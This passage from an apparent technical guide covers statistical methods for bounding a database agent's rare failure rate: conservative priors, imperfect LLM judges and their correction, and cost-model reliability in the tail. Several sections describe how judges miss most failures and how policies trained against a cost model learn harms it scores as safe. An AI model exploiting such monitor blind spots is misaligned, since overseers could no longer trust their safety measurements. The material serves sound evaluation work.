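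Infinitely many priors fit these statements. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the general method, the analyst updates every one of them and reports the worst result. In practice, a theorem identifies the worst prior. For a clean record and a claimed bound b that is higher than ε, the reasoning is short:

1. The tester must place probability θ on rates at or below ε. A clean record favours low rates, so the most pessimistic choice is to put all of it at ε, where it gains least from the test.
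2. The remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. Any part of it below b would help the claim, so the worst prior puts it all just above b, the place where a bad policy is likeliest to survive the test.

The posterior confidence that the rate is below b is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Setting this to 95 percent and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (b − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set b to the human death rate and the goal to a rate 100 times lower. If a company is 90 percent confident before testing that its vehicles meet the goal, it needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If it is 10 percent confident, it needs 476 million.

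The same formula applies to the database agent. Take b as 1 in 100,000 and suppose the company's goal was 1 in a million.

| Prior confidence that the agent meets the goal | Clean tasks for 95 percent confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 571,000 |
| 50 percent | 327,000 |
| 80 percent | 173,000 |
| 90 percent | 83,000 |
| 95 percent | 0 |

The rule of three requires 300,000 clean tasks, so the prior reduces the testing needed only if the company starts out more than about 56 percent confident. No number of clean tasks will support a bound below the goal, because the stated beliefs give no reason to trust such a bound.

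After a failure, this approach can also require more miles than a uniform prior would. To claim a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, Zhao and colleagues need 3.88 billion miles even with 90 percent prior confidence. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely and here agrees with Clopper–Pearson, 1.15 billion miles are enough. They also warn that the worst prior depends on the question, so an analyst who uses the worst prior for a confidence bound to predict the average failure rate will be too optimistic.

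### Whether the prior carries the claim

The last row of the table illustrates the obvious objection that a company can reduce the testing it needs by starting out more confident. A company that starts out 95 percent confident needs no tests, and one that starts at 90 percent only has to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. An agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 44 percent chance of passing the 83,000-task test, compared with 5 percent for the 300,000-task test, so the shorter test may well not reveal that a starting confidence of 90 percent was too high.

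Zhao and colleagues answer that every Bayesian calculation has a prior, and that two stated numbers are easier to defend or attack than a whole curve chosen for convenience. They say the confidence could come from a simple subsystem, such as one that only brings a self-driving car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional means and look up how similar ones have performed. The database agent's permissions check might be another such subsystem.

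This is a good answer for a small, well-understood safeguard, but a much weaker one for a trained network. The track record is also hard to get. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts from ignorance and sees all n earlier products succeed should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 percent takes eight earlier products that all met the goal. If the goal is a failure rate of 1 in a million, somebody must already have run each of those products for millions of tasks to know that it met the goal.

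### Correlated tests

The n in 3/n counts independent runs. Suppose the company reached 300,000 runs by running 10,000 different tasks 30 times each. If the agent always fails on certain tasks and never on others, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3 in 10,000, thirty times higher than 3 in 300,000. This bound holds however the repeats depend on each other, provided the 10,000 tasks are a random sample.

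Failures also cluster because one bad situation leads to another, or because a first failure corrupts the system's internal state. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who has some doubt about independence. They found that if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, a long clean record eventually lowers that confidence. A clean record can even leave the assessor less confident than a record with a few failures would, presumably because a long run of successes also fits a system whose successes come in streaks, and a streak reveals little about the overall failure rate. They also found cases where assuming independence did no harm.

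A log that only counts failures also doesn't separate minor failures from catastrophic ones. For example, a permissions check might wrongly block a command, which is a nuisance, or wrongly allow one, which may destroy the database. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when a log does not distinguish such types, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic.

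### A model that changes before release

If the company repairs the agent after the test, the 300,000 clean tasks come from a version it no longer plans to release. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault and make the software worse by any amount, so the strict response is to restart the count of clean tasks from zero.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor count part of the old version's record toward the new version, if the assessor can say how likely the new one is to be no worse. In Zhao and colleagues' example, version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claimed bound on its death rate. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that version B is no worse, B needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, B needs 170 million, more than A needed. The 170 million figure comes from the worst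 case, in which A was very safe and B's death rate is slightly above the bound, and A's record is no evidence against this.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of either keeping all of an old record or discarding it when the context changes. In their example, the same car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without failures can then replace about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves changes to the system itself for later work.

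### Stopping when the results look good

If a tester plans 300,000 tasks but extends the test to 474,000 after seeing one failure, a total of one failure still supports the claim. However, the extension raises the probability that an agent exactly at the limit passes from 5 percent to 7.6 percent. Allowing up to three such extensions raises it to about 11 percent, and each further one raises it more.

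Reporting only the clean batches is worse. If the tester runs 14 separate batches of 300,000 tasks, an agent whose failure rate is at the limit has a 51 percent chance of producing at least one clean batch. A company that tests 14 equally bad candidate models, with one batch each, has the same chance of finding one that passes and releasing it.

The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of tasks in advance and counting every run, or by dividing the 5 percent among a planned number of looks at the data. A Bayesian calculation uses only the outcomes, so extending the test does not change how the tester should update. Leaving out a failed batch makes both kinds of calculation wrong.

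### What a clean record supports

If the company kept to its plan, its 300,000 tasks without a data loss support a rate below 1 in 100,000 for version 3, as long as the permissions check and the mix of tasks stay the same. At a million tasks a week, that could still mean an average of up to ten data losses a week.

The company may care more about how long the clean record will last. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other evidence should put the probability of a loss at one half within the next 300,000 tasks and at 10 in 11 within the next 3 million. The observer can be 95 percent confident of avoiding a loss only for about the next 16,000 tasks.

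This favours a gradual release. Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies for self-driving cars, in which developers, insurers and government share the liability. Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal scheme, "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator limits early use to what the record supports and expands it as safe operation accumulates. The first customers then supply part of the evidence, so the company would have to justify the risk to them using only the 300,000 test tasks.

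## Using an imperfect judge and correcting for its errors

The company's clean record of 300,000 tasks supports its claim only if every outcome was labelled correctly. In practice, there are too many task logs for people to read, so a language model judge reads them and flags tasks in which the agent seems to have permanently lost data. The judge misses some real losses and flags some tasks in which no data was permanently lost.

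### From flags to failures

Suppose the agent runs a million tasks and its true tail rate p is 1 in 100,000. The judge has a sensitivity s of 0.9 and a false alarm rate a of 0.001, so it correctly passes 99.9 percent of harmless tasks. On average, its verdicts divide up like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless tasks | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
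| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

The flagged rate, g, is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate. It includes the false alarms and leaves out the misses, so undoing both gives the true rate:

p = g − (false alarms / all tasks) + (misses / all tasks)

Suppose that in a million tasks the judge flags 1,009 as failures, of which 1,000 are false alarms, and misses 1 real failure. The true number of failures is then 1,009 − 1,000 + 1 = 10. This correction holds by definition for any judge, however bad, but the tester knows only the number of flags.

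The raw flagged rate is too high when false alarms outnumber misses, which happens when p is below a/(a + 1 − s), or about 1 in 100 for this judge. Above that threshold, misses outnumber false alarms and the raw rate is too low.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

False alarms make up a share a(1 − p) of all tasks, and misses make up (1 − s)p. Putting these into the identity and collecting terms gives

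g = a + (s − a)p

and therefore

p = (g − a) / (s − a)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate s and a from a calibration set of outcomes that have both a human label and a verdict from the judge.

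In the example, the corrected failure rate is (0.00100899 − 0.001)/0.899, which is exactly 1 in 100,000. The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false alarm rate, *a*, changes the result greatly. The company would get a failure rate of 12 in 100,000 if it believed *a* was 0.0009, and minus 10 in 100,000 if it believed *a* was 0.0011.

Errors of that size are normal. A false alarm rate estimated from 100,000 harmless tasks has a standard error of √(0.001 × 0.999/100,000), or about 0.0001, which is ten times the rate the company wants to measure. Lee and colleagues combine this with the other sources of error. For n judged outcomes, m₀ harmless calibration items and m₁ real failures, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

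[g(1 − g)/n + (1 − p)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − a)²

With a million judged tasks, 100,000 harmless calibration tasks and 100 known failures, the standard error is about 12 in 100,000, and the 95 percent interval runs from zero to roughly 24 in 100,000. The harmless calibration tasks account for nine tenths of the variance and the known failures for almost none. Even if the company knew a exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would leave a standard error of 3.5 in 100,000. The company would need about 100 million judged tasks and as many harmless calibration tasks to reduce the standard error to half of p. A tester with perfect labels would need 400,000 tasks to do the same.

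The correction also needs a false-alarm rate measured on items that are all harmless. Ordinary tasks are unsuitable, even though failures are rare, because they contain failures at the same rate p. If every flag on them is counted as a false alarm, the correction subtracts the real failures along with the false alarms and returns zero.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) give a formula for when calibrating a judge takes fewer human labels than labelling a random sample and counting. The formula favours the judge because it ignores the cost of running it and assumes an ideal mix of calibration items. Even so, in the database example, calibrating the judge would take about 124 times as many human labels as labelling a random sample.

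Judges often fail this comparison even when the model they judge makes frequent errors. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which GPT-5.5 gets about one question in five wrong. Only 6 of the 56 pairings saved any labels, and none did on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would save labels. GPT-5.5 correctly judged 89 percent of the answers from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B and cut the labels needed by about a third. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers but would have quadrupled the labels needed.

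### Testing against a limit

A company that only wants to show that its agent's failure rate is below a limit α can calculate how often the judge would flag an agent exactly at that limit. This flagged rate is a + (s − a)α, where s is the share of failures the judge flags and a is the share of non-failures it flags. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this rate as the threshold for a test, estimating s and a from human labels and lowering the threshold to allow for error in those estimates. The agent passes if its flagged rate is below this lowered threshold. For large samples, the paper proves that an agent whose failure rate is at or above α passes no more often than the chosen error rate, such as 5 percent, plus a remainder that shrinks as the samples grow.

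Their main simulation uses a limit of 25 percent, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They also tried the test on two collections of toxic or hateful comments and on a small model's answers to risky questions. The test approved safe models more often than one based on the human labels alone when the judge was good, but did worse when the judge was poor. It always did worse than an ideal version given the exact values of s and a, and they call this difference the "oracle gap".

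At a limit of 1 in 100,000, the company would have to distinguish a flagged rate of 0.001009 from one of 0.001000. Feng and colleagues give an exact condition for their test to beat direct human labelling. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the database judge would need a false alarm rate below about 7 in a million to meet it, which is less than the failure rate itself. Its actual false alarm rate is more than 100 times that threshold. Its sensitivity would also be hard to estimate, because 100 random human labels would have a one in a thousand chance of including a real failure. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest exact bounds such as Clopper–Pearson.

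When labels are scarce, one option is to assume limits on how bad the judge can be. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, search for the failure rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate that make the observed labels most probable, but restrict the judge's two rates to set intervals. This makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample, but can bias it if an interval excludes the true rate. In their experiments, the mean squared error was up to about 9 percent lower than that of comparable methods. A version that treats outcomes separately according to the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30 percent.

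The intervals normally come from the same human labels. Shen and colleagues start with a uniform distribution for each rate, update it on the labels and keep the middle 75 percent. If the labelled set has no real failures, the distribution for sensitivity stays uniform and the interval runs from 0.125 to 0.875. That interval excludes the database judge's true sensitivity of 0.9. A tester can instead set the intervals from outside knowledge, but then has to defend that knowledge.

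### Reviewing the flags and auditing the rest

The company can avoid estimating the false alarm rate by having people check every flag. That takes 1,009 reviews, which is manageable, and confirms 9 failures. The false alarm term then drops out of the identity, so the company only has to estimate how many failures the judge missed among the 998,991 unflagged tasks.

Suppose reviewers read a random 3,000 of the unflagged logs and find no miss. By the rule of three, the rate of misses could still be 1 in 1,000, so the upper bound on p is also about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate. To show that misses occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged logs without finding a miss, which is as many as they would have to read without a judge.

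The judge does not help with the final bound either. If people find no failures in those 300,000 reviews, which has a 74 percent chance, the company can combine a bound on the confirmed failures with a bound on the failures the judge missed and claim a rate below about 3 in 100,000. If people had instead labelled 300,000 random tasks and found the expected three failures, the bound would be 2.6 in 100,000.

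Choi and colleagues show that sorting outcomes into groups by a confidence score is statistically valid even when the score is badly calibrated, as long as reviewers sample at random within each group and weight the groups by size. Reviewing the most suspicious logs first is a good way to find misses and can sharpen an estimate, but it barely changes the upper bound. If reviewers read the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged logs, about 989,000 remain, and getting the same bound on the misses among those still takes about 297,000 reviews that find none.

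Without reviews of unflagged tasks, the data set almost no limit. Choi and colleagues calculate the range of true rates that a partly labelled set allows by supposing first that every unlabelled outcome is fine and then that every one is a failure. After checking all the flags and nothing else, the company knows only that p lies between 9 in a million and 99.9 percent. **A judge gives no useful upper bound unless somebody has trusted labels on outcomes it did not flag, or is willing to assume something about its sensitivity.**

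Such an assumption is powerful. Real failures that the judge flags occur at rate s × p, and 9 confirmed failures in a million tasks put that rate below 1.57 in 100,000. Dividing by the lowest sensitivity the company is willing to assume gives a bound on p:

| Sensitivity is at least | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 in 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 7.9 in 100,000 |
| 0.02 | 79 in 100,000 |

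This takes about 1,000 reviews instead of 300,000, but the result depends on the assumption, so the company will want evidence for it. If the judge flags all 29 of 29 known failures, its sensitivity on failures of that kind is at least 0.9 with 95 percent confidence. Either of the two bounds could then be wrong, so the result for p holds with only 90 percent confidence. Finding 29 failures by random sampling would take about 2.9 million correctly labelled tasks, so the company will have to use old incidents or failures that its engineers staged, and assume that the judge recognises the agent's future failures just as often.

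### Judges that miss most failures

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured sensitivity on a working product, an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model judge scored the agent's conversations, and an automatic gate decided whether each one passed. They compared the gate's results with a full human reading of the transcripts. In one batch, people found 9 recurring problems and the gate had caught 2. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none. With all batches pooled, the gate caught about 18 percent of the recurring problems.

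These numbers are small and come from one product, and the conversations were computer-generated and weighted toward difficult cases, so the pattern of misses is more informative than the numbers. The judge sometimes caught errors visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language. It was much worse at catching errors that depend on several turns, such as an item in the cart that nobody ordered.

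Most of the fault, however, lay in how the system recorded and used the judge's findings. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order. The scoring form had no category for either, and 113 of the 114 conversations lost marks under "brand voice". Neither the notes nor the lost marks affected the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The formula should therefore use the sensitivity of the whole process, from the log to the number in the report. A company that tests its judge by asking it directly about known failures may measure a much higher sensitivity.

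Rogan–Gladen stops working on the batch with no flags. With g at zero, the formula gives −a/(s − a), which is zero or less whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can bound the true rate from a judge that flags nothing without independent human data. If the database judge had passed all 300,000 of the company's tasks, the upper bound would be 1 in 100,000 divided by the judge's sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.18, that is 5.6 in 100,000, well above the company's claim, and at a sensitivity of zero there is no bound.

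A judge can also look accurate because of the sample it was tested on. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe how Meta tried to estimate the share of scam accounts on a messaging service. Experts had labelled about 42,000 accounts from a review queue, which contained far more flagged accounts than the service as a whole. One of the three candidate judges, a larger-scale human review, agreed strongly with the experts on that queue. After the team reweighted the sample to resemble all accounts, the human review had a sensitivity of 17 percent, and the two language model judges reached 32 and 30 percent. The reweighting also lowered the estimated share of scams from 31.9 to 3.0 percent, and the team rejected all three judges. The reweighting was unstable, so the 3.0 percent is a best guess. Meta altered the published figures for confidentiality but says it kept their relative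 sizes.

A company that calibrates its judge on logs the judge itself flagged will overestimate the judge's sensitivity. Failures that the judge missed never enter the set, so its measured sensitivity comes out near 100 percent.

Human reviewers also miss failures. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and 8 conversations were on both lists. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed. If reviewers of the unflagged database logs also catch only about half of the failures, 300,000 reviews that find none bound the rate of missed failures at 2 in 100,000. The company would need 600,000 such reviews to get the bound of 1 in 100,000 it wanted.

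### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge without estimating its sensitivity or false alarm rate. The tester takes the flagged rate over a large set of outcomes and adds a correction from a small random set that people have labelled:

estimate = (flagged rate in the large set) + (true failure rate − flagged rate in the labelled set)

The second bracket equals misses minus false alarms, so the formula is the identity from the start of the section with the unknown part estimated from a sample. The estimate is correct on average, however bad the judge is, provided the labelled set is a random sample of the same outcomes.

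Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples it varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Lee and colleagues reply that it can be biased when the calibration set differs from the test set, whereas Rogan–Gladen stays correct as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both. With Rogan–Gladen, a tester can therefore deliberately add known failures to the calibration set, which is useful when failures are rare.

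Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, simulated the method in good conditions, with a true rate of 55 percent and a correlation of 0.9 between judge and human labels. Adding 1,000 judged outcomes to 500 human labels gave the same precision as about 1,100 human labels alone.

For the database agent, correcting the judge's errors gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. In 10,000 randomly chosen tasks with human labels, the company should expect about ten false alarms, give or take three, and most likely no real failure. Chance variation in the number of false alarms gives the corrected estimate a standard error of about 32 in 100,000. If the company ignored the judge and just counted failures in the same 10,000 labels, the standard error would be about 3 in 100,000. By Chen and colleagues' formula, using the judge multiplies the variance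 by 100.

A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = (true failure rate in the labelled set) + λ × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the labelled set)

At λ = 1 this is the original estimator, and at λ = 0 it is the plain human count. The best value for the database judge is about 0.009, so the tuned version almost ignores it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method using such a judge and randomly chosen labels can make the human labels worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For rare failures, ρ² is roughly the sensitivity multiplied by the share of flags that are real. Only a very low false alarm rate makes it large:

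| False alarm rate | Share of flags that are real | ρ² | Most that 10,000 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 percent | 0.008 | 10,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 percent | 0.07 | 10,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 47 percent | 0.43 | 17,400 |
| 1 in 1 million | 90 percent | 0.81 | 52,600 |

In work on comparing translation systems, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) arrive at the same quantity in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* They find that an automatic score saves a share of human labels equal to about ρ², which here is less than 1 percent. For planning a test, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives sample-size formulas that reduce to the classical ones when the predictions are uninformative, as this judge's nearly are.

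Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge that is wrong more often than the policy it evaluates can at best double the effective number of labels. They had new, highly capable models in mind, but the condition almost always holds when a policy's failures are very rare. The database agent succeeds on 99.999 percent of tasks, so the judge would have to be wrong on fewer than 1 in 100,000 to do better than double. It agrees with the truth on 99.9 percent of tasks, while a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 99.999 percent.

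These ceilings also assume that the tester knows the best λ, which is normally estimated from the labelled set. A labelled set of 10,000 random tasks has a 90 percent chance of containing no real failure. In that case the estimates of λ and p are both zero, and the usual formula gives a confidence interval with no width. Martinon and colleagues recommend such intervals from about 50 labels upward and resampling methods below that, which suits failure rates near one half. Resampling doesn't help here, because every resample of a set without failures also contains no failures. The valid upper bound is 3 in 10,000, from the rule of three, which is the same bound the tester would get without the judge.

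Testers can sample doubtful cases more often for human labeling and weight each label by one over its chance of selection, a method that Martinon and colleagues' software supports. Suppose a million database logs contain 10 failures and the judge flags all but one of them. If reviewers read every flagged log and a random 3,000 of the unflagged ones, each unflagged log they read represents 333, so a missed failure they find counts as 333 failures. The estimate is unbiased. In 332 cases out of 333, the reviewers don't pick the missed failure, and the estimate is 9 in a million, close to the true 10. In the remaining case, it is 342 in a million.

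## Checking whether a learned cost model holds in the tail

The database company could use a cost model's severity scores instead of a judge's yes-or-no answers to rank its 300,000 tasks, then read the logs of the highest-scoring ones to see how close the agent came to a serious loss. This works only if the most harmful outcomes get the highest scores. Developers seldom know whether that is true, because they train and test cost models mostly on outcomes far milder than a catastrophe.

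### How a cost model learns from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two outcomes is worse than to put a number on either. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, a method of training language models that later papers build on, had crowdworkers compare pairs of answers to the same request. Their cost model is a neural network that gives each answer a score U, and training adjusts it until the scores predict the workers' choices:

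P(workers judge A more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

When two answers have equal cost scores, the model predicts even odds on which one workers will judge more harmful. When the scores differ by 3, it predicts a 95 percent chance that they will choose the higher-scoring answer. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these predictions, so comparisons alone cannot show which score separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues therefore also had workers mark each answer safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They trained the model to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below.

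The gap between two scores reflects how reliably people pick the same answer as worse, not how much worse it is. If workers agree as often that losing one file is worse than losing none as they do that losing the whole database is worse than losing one file, the two gaps will be equal. The safe and unsafe labels don't measure the degree of harm either. We therefore don't know where a threshold such as "data that we cannot restore within a day" falls on the scale until somebody labels outcomes near it.

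Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds. On test data, the three models ranked 74 to 76 percent of pairs correctly. The first model's classifications of answers as safe or unsafe were correct 95.6 percent of the time, but the second and third models' were correct only 84.5 and 85.9 percent of the time. The researchers began adding requests from deliberate attacks in the second round, which may explain the drop.

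### Good averages with a bad tail

These accuracies are averages over a test set, so a rare kind of failure hardly affects them. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a learned model that scores a robot's work from camera images, on a task where the robot had to open the middle drawer. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

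The overall figure is a weighted average across kinds of failure. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17 percent of the total, and the rest were mostly attempts that achieved little. Robometer must have ranked the rest below successes about 91 percent of the time, since 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 is about 0.85. If the wrong drawer had been one failure in a thousand, ranking it above every success would have lowered the overall figure by only a tenth of a percentage point.

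Averaging the cost can also hide rare, high-cost cases. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost score of zero or less, but this was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they required only that the average score stay below a limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested what such a limit allows in simulated navigation tasks. Policies trained with one standard algorithm had an average cost of 19 per episode, within the budget of 25, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. The simulator counts violations exactly, so this result involved no proxy error, whereas a learned cost model adds its own mistakes.

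### When extreme scores are mostly error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when an extreme score reflects the true value and when it reflects error. They wrote about rewards, where high scores are good, but the mathematics is the same for costs. Let the score be the true cost plus an error:

U = C + X

One of their theorems has four conditions:

- The error X is independent of the true cost C.
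- C has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means roughly that when the sum of two errors is very large, one huge error is almost always responsible.
- C has a sufficiently thinner tail than X: for some p > 1, t^p × P(C > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

The average true cost of outcomes that score above t then approaches the average true cost of all outcomes as t rises, so in the limit the highest-scoring logs are no worse on average than a random sample. A companion theorem covers errors X with very thin tails, where P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero. If the true cost C is independent of such errors and has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average true cost of outcomes that score above t grows without bound as t rises, so very high scores do indicate severe harm.

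Suppose the true cost exceeds the company's threshold in 1 task in a million, and the model's error alone exceeds it in 1 task in 10,000. If harmless tasks have true costs near zero, about 101 tasks in a million score above the threshold, and 100 of them are harmless. Estimating the tail rate by counting these scores would overstate it by a factor of about 100.

The company might try flagging only scores above twice the threshold. If errors become four times rarer with each doubling in size and true costs fall off exponentially, 25 harmless tasks in a million are still flagged, but only 1 task in a trillion has a true cost that high. Real failures therefore make up an even smaller share of the stricter list. If instead errors follow a bell curve and true costs become four times rarer with each doubling, errors exceed twice the threshold about once in 20 trillion tasks and true costs once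 in 4 million. Nearly everything on the stricter list is then a real failure, but the list misses roughly three quarters of all real failures.

Whether a cost model's errors are independent of the true cost matters as much as how thin their tails are. A model can be exactly right about severe outcomes and still fill the top of its ranking with ordinary ones. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The model makes no errors on values beyond 1 in either direction, but its errors on the ordinary values in between follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have thin tails and average zero at every true value, yet a score above 6 comes from an ordinary outcome over a million times as often as from an outcome whose true value is above 6.

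*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the true value and the error are independent. If both follow bell curves and the true value varies more, extreme scores still mean extreme true values, even when the true value and the error are correlated. In another example, large errors occur mainly where the true value is small. The true value then falls towards its minimum as the score rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. A tester therefore can't show that a cost model holds in the tail just by showing that its errors have fairly thin tails.

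Measuring the error's tail would require the true cost. Kwa and colleagues instead examined the scores from two open reward models, using samples of 16,000 to 30,000 texts. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, which suggests the errors are too, but samples of that size contain only a few events as rare as 1 in 10,000. The researchers also think independence fails in practice, because earlier work found that true quality declined when training raised a reward model's score too far. Compressing the scores into a range from 0 to 1 removes the heavy tail but keeps the order of the outcomes, so the same harmless tasks stay at the top.

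### Training against the cost model leaves its misses

Unlike the policy considered so far, a policy trained to lower its cost score can be rewarded for exploiting the model's errors, because it can lower the score either by avoiding harm or by causing harm that the model scores as safe.

Suppose the agent fails in 1 percent of tasks before training and the cost model catches 90 percent of those failures. If training removes every failure that the model catches and no others, the agent still fails in 0.1 percent of tasks. The failure rate has fallen tenfold, but the model's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, has dropped from 90 percent to zero. If training removes only 99 percent of the failures that the model catches, the model's sensitivity to the remaining failures is about 8 percent.

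A tester who sees no flags in 300,000 tasks and relies on the old sensitivity of 0.9 will use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.1 in 100,000. The true rate is 1 in 1,000, about ninety times that bound.

Training on a model's scores can also make the failures it misses more common. Luo and colleagues trained the drawer-opening policy on Robometer's scores. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 percent, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 percent, which the success rate alone would not have shown. When they trained it on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, which is within sampling error. On a physical robot, the wrong drawer opened in 8.3 percent of trials before training, 24.2 percent after training on Robometer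 and 10 percent after training on the simulator's record. Robometer gave most of the original policy's failures low scores because the robot achieved little. It scored opening the wrong drawer much higher because that looked like progress, so training replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

Developers usually limit how far training can move a policy from its starting point. They measure this distance with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained policies give to each output. Kwa and colleagues prove that this limit can fail when scores have a heavy tail. Some policies reach an arbitrarily good average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original, by making a few extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more likely. The equivalent for costs is a mistaken, extremely low score. If 999 tasks score +1 and one scores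 −1,000 by mistake, the average is just below zero, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero on average cost. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting Rényi divergence instead keeps the average score finite for a broad class of heavy tails. This limits how much the score can inflate, but the true harm can still be large when the score is good.

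**The judge used to measure a policy should therefore be independent of the model used to train it, meaning that the two miss different failures.** In the example, a second judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 on the remaining failures would flag 0.05 percent of tasks, and the tester could correct for its misses. A second network trained on the same labels may miss most of the same failures as the first and flag far fewer tasks. For the database agent, a check that counts the records before and after each task is more independent than another model that reads the same logs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to watch for this problem during training by comparing the scores from the model in use with those from a reference model kept out of training. A widening gap is a warning, but the absence of a gap is reassuring only if the reference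 model has different faults.

### Two cost models on the same 1,000 answers

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues compared the Safe RLHF cost model with their own, CS-RLHF, which learns only from safe and unsafe labels. They trained CS-RLHF on the Safe RLHF training data and tested both models on the same 1,000 answers.

| | Safe RLHF model | CS-RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
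| Safe answers flagged, out of 466 | 422 | 22 |
| Unsafe answers missed, out of 534 | 0 | 8 |
| False alarm rate | 90.6 percent | 4.7 percent |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.6 percent | 2.7 percent |

The CS-RLHF model is more accurate overall, at 97 percent against 58 percent for the Safe RLHF model. The Safe RLHF model misses fewer unsafe answers, which helps in bounding the tail rate, but it flags so many safe answers that people would have to review almost everything. Even the CS-RLHF model would wrongly flag about 47,000 of every million harmless tasks.

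Neither column gives the sensitivity on catastrophic answers, because the labels do not record severity. If 8 of the 534 unsafe answers were catastrophic and the CS-RLHF model missed exactly those, its sensitivity would still be 98.5 percent across all unsafe answers but zero on the catastrophic ones. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that a binary label leaves out how severe a harm is.

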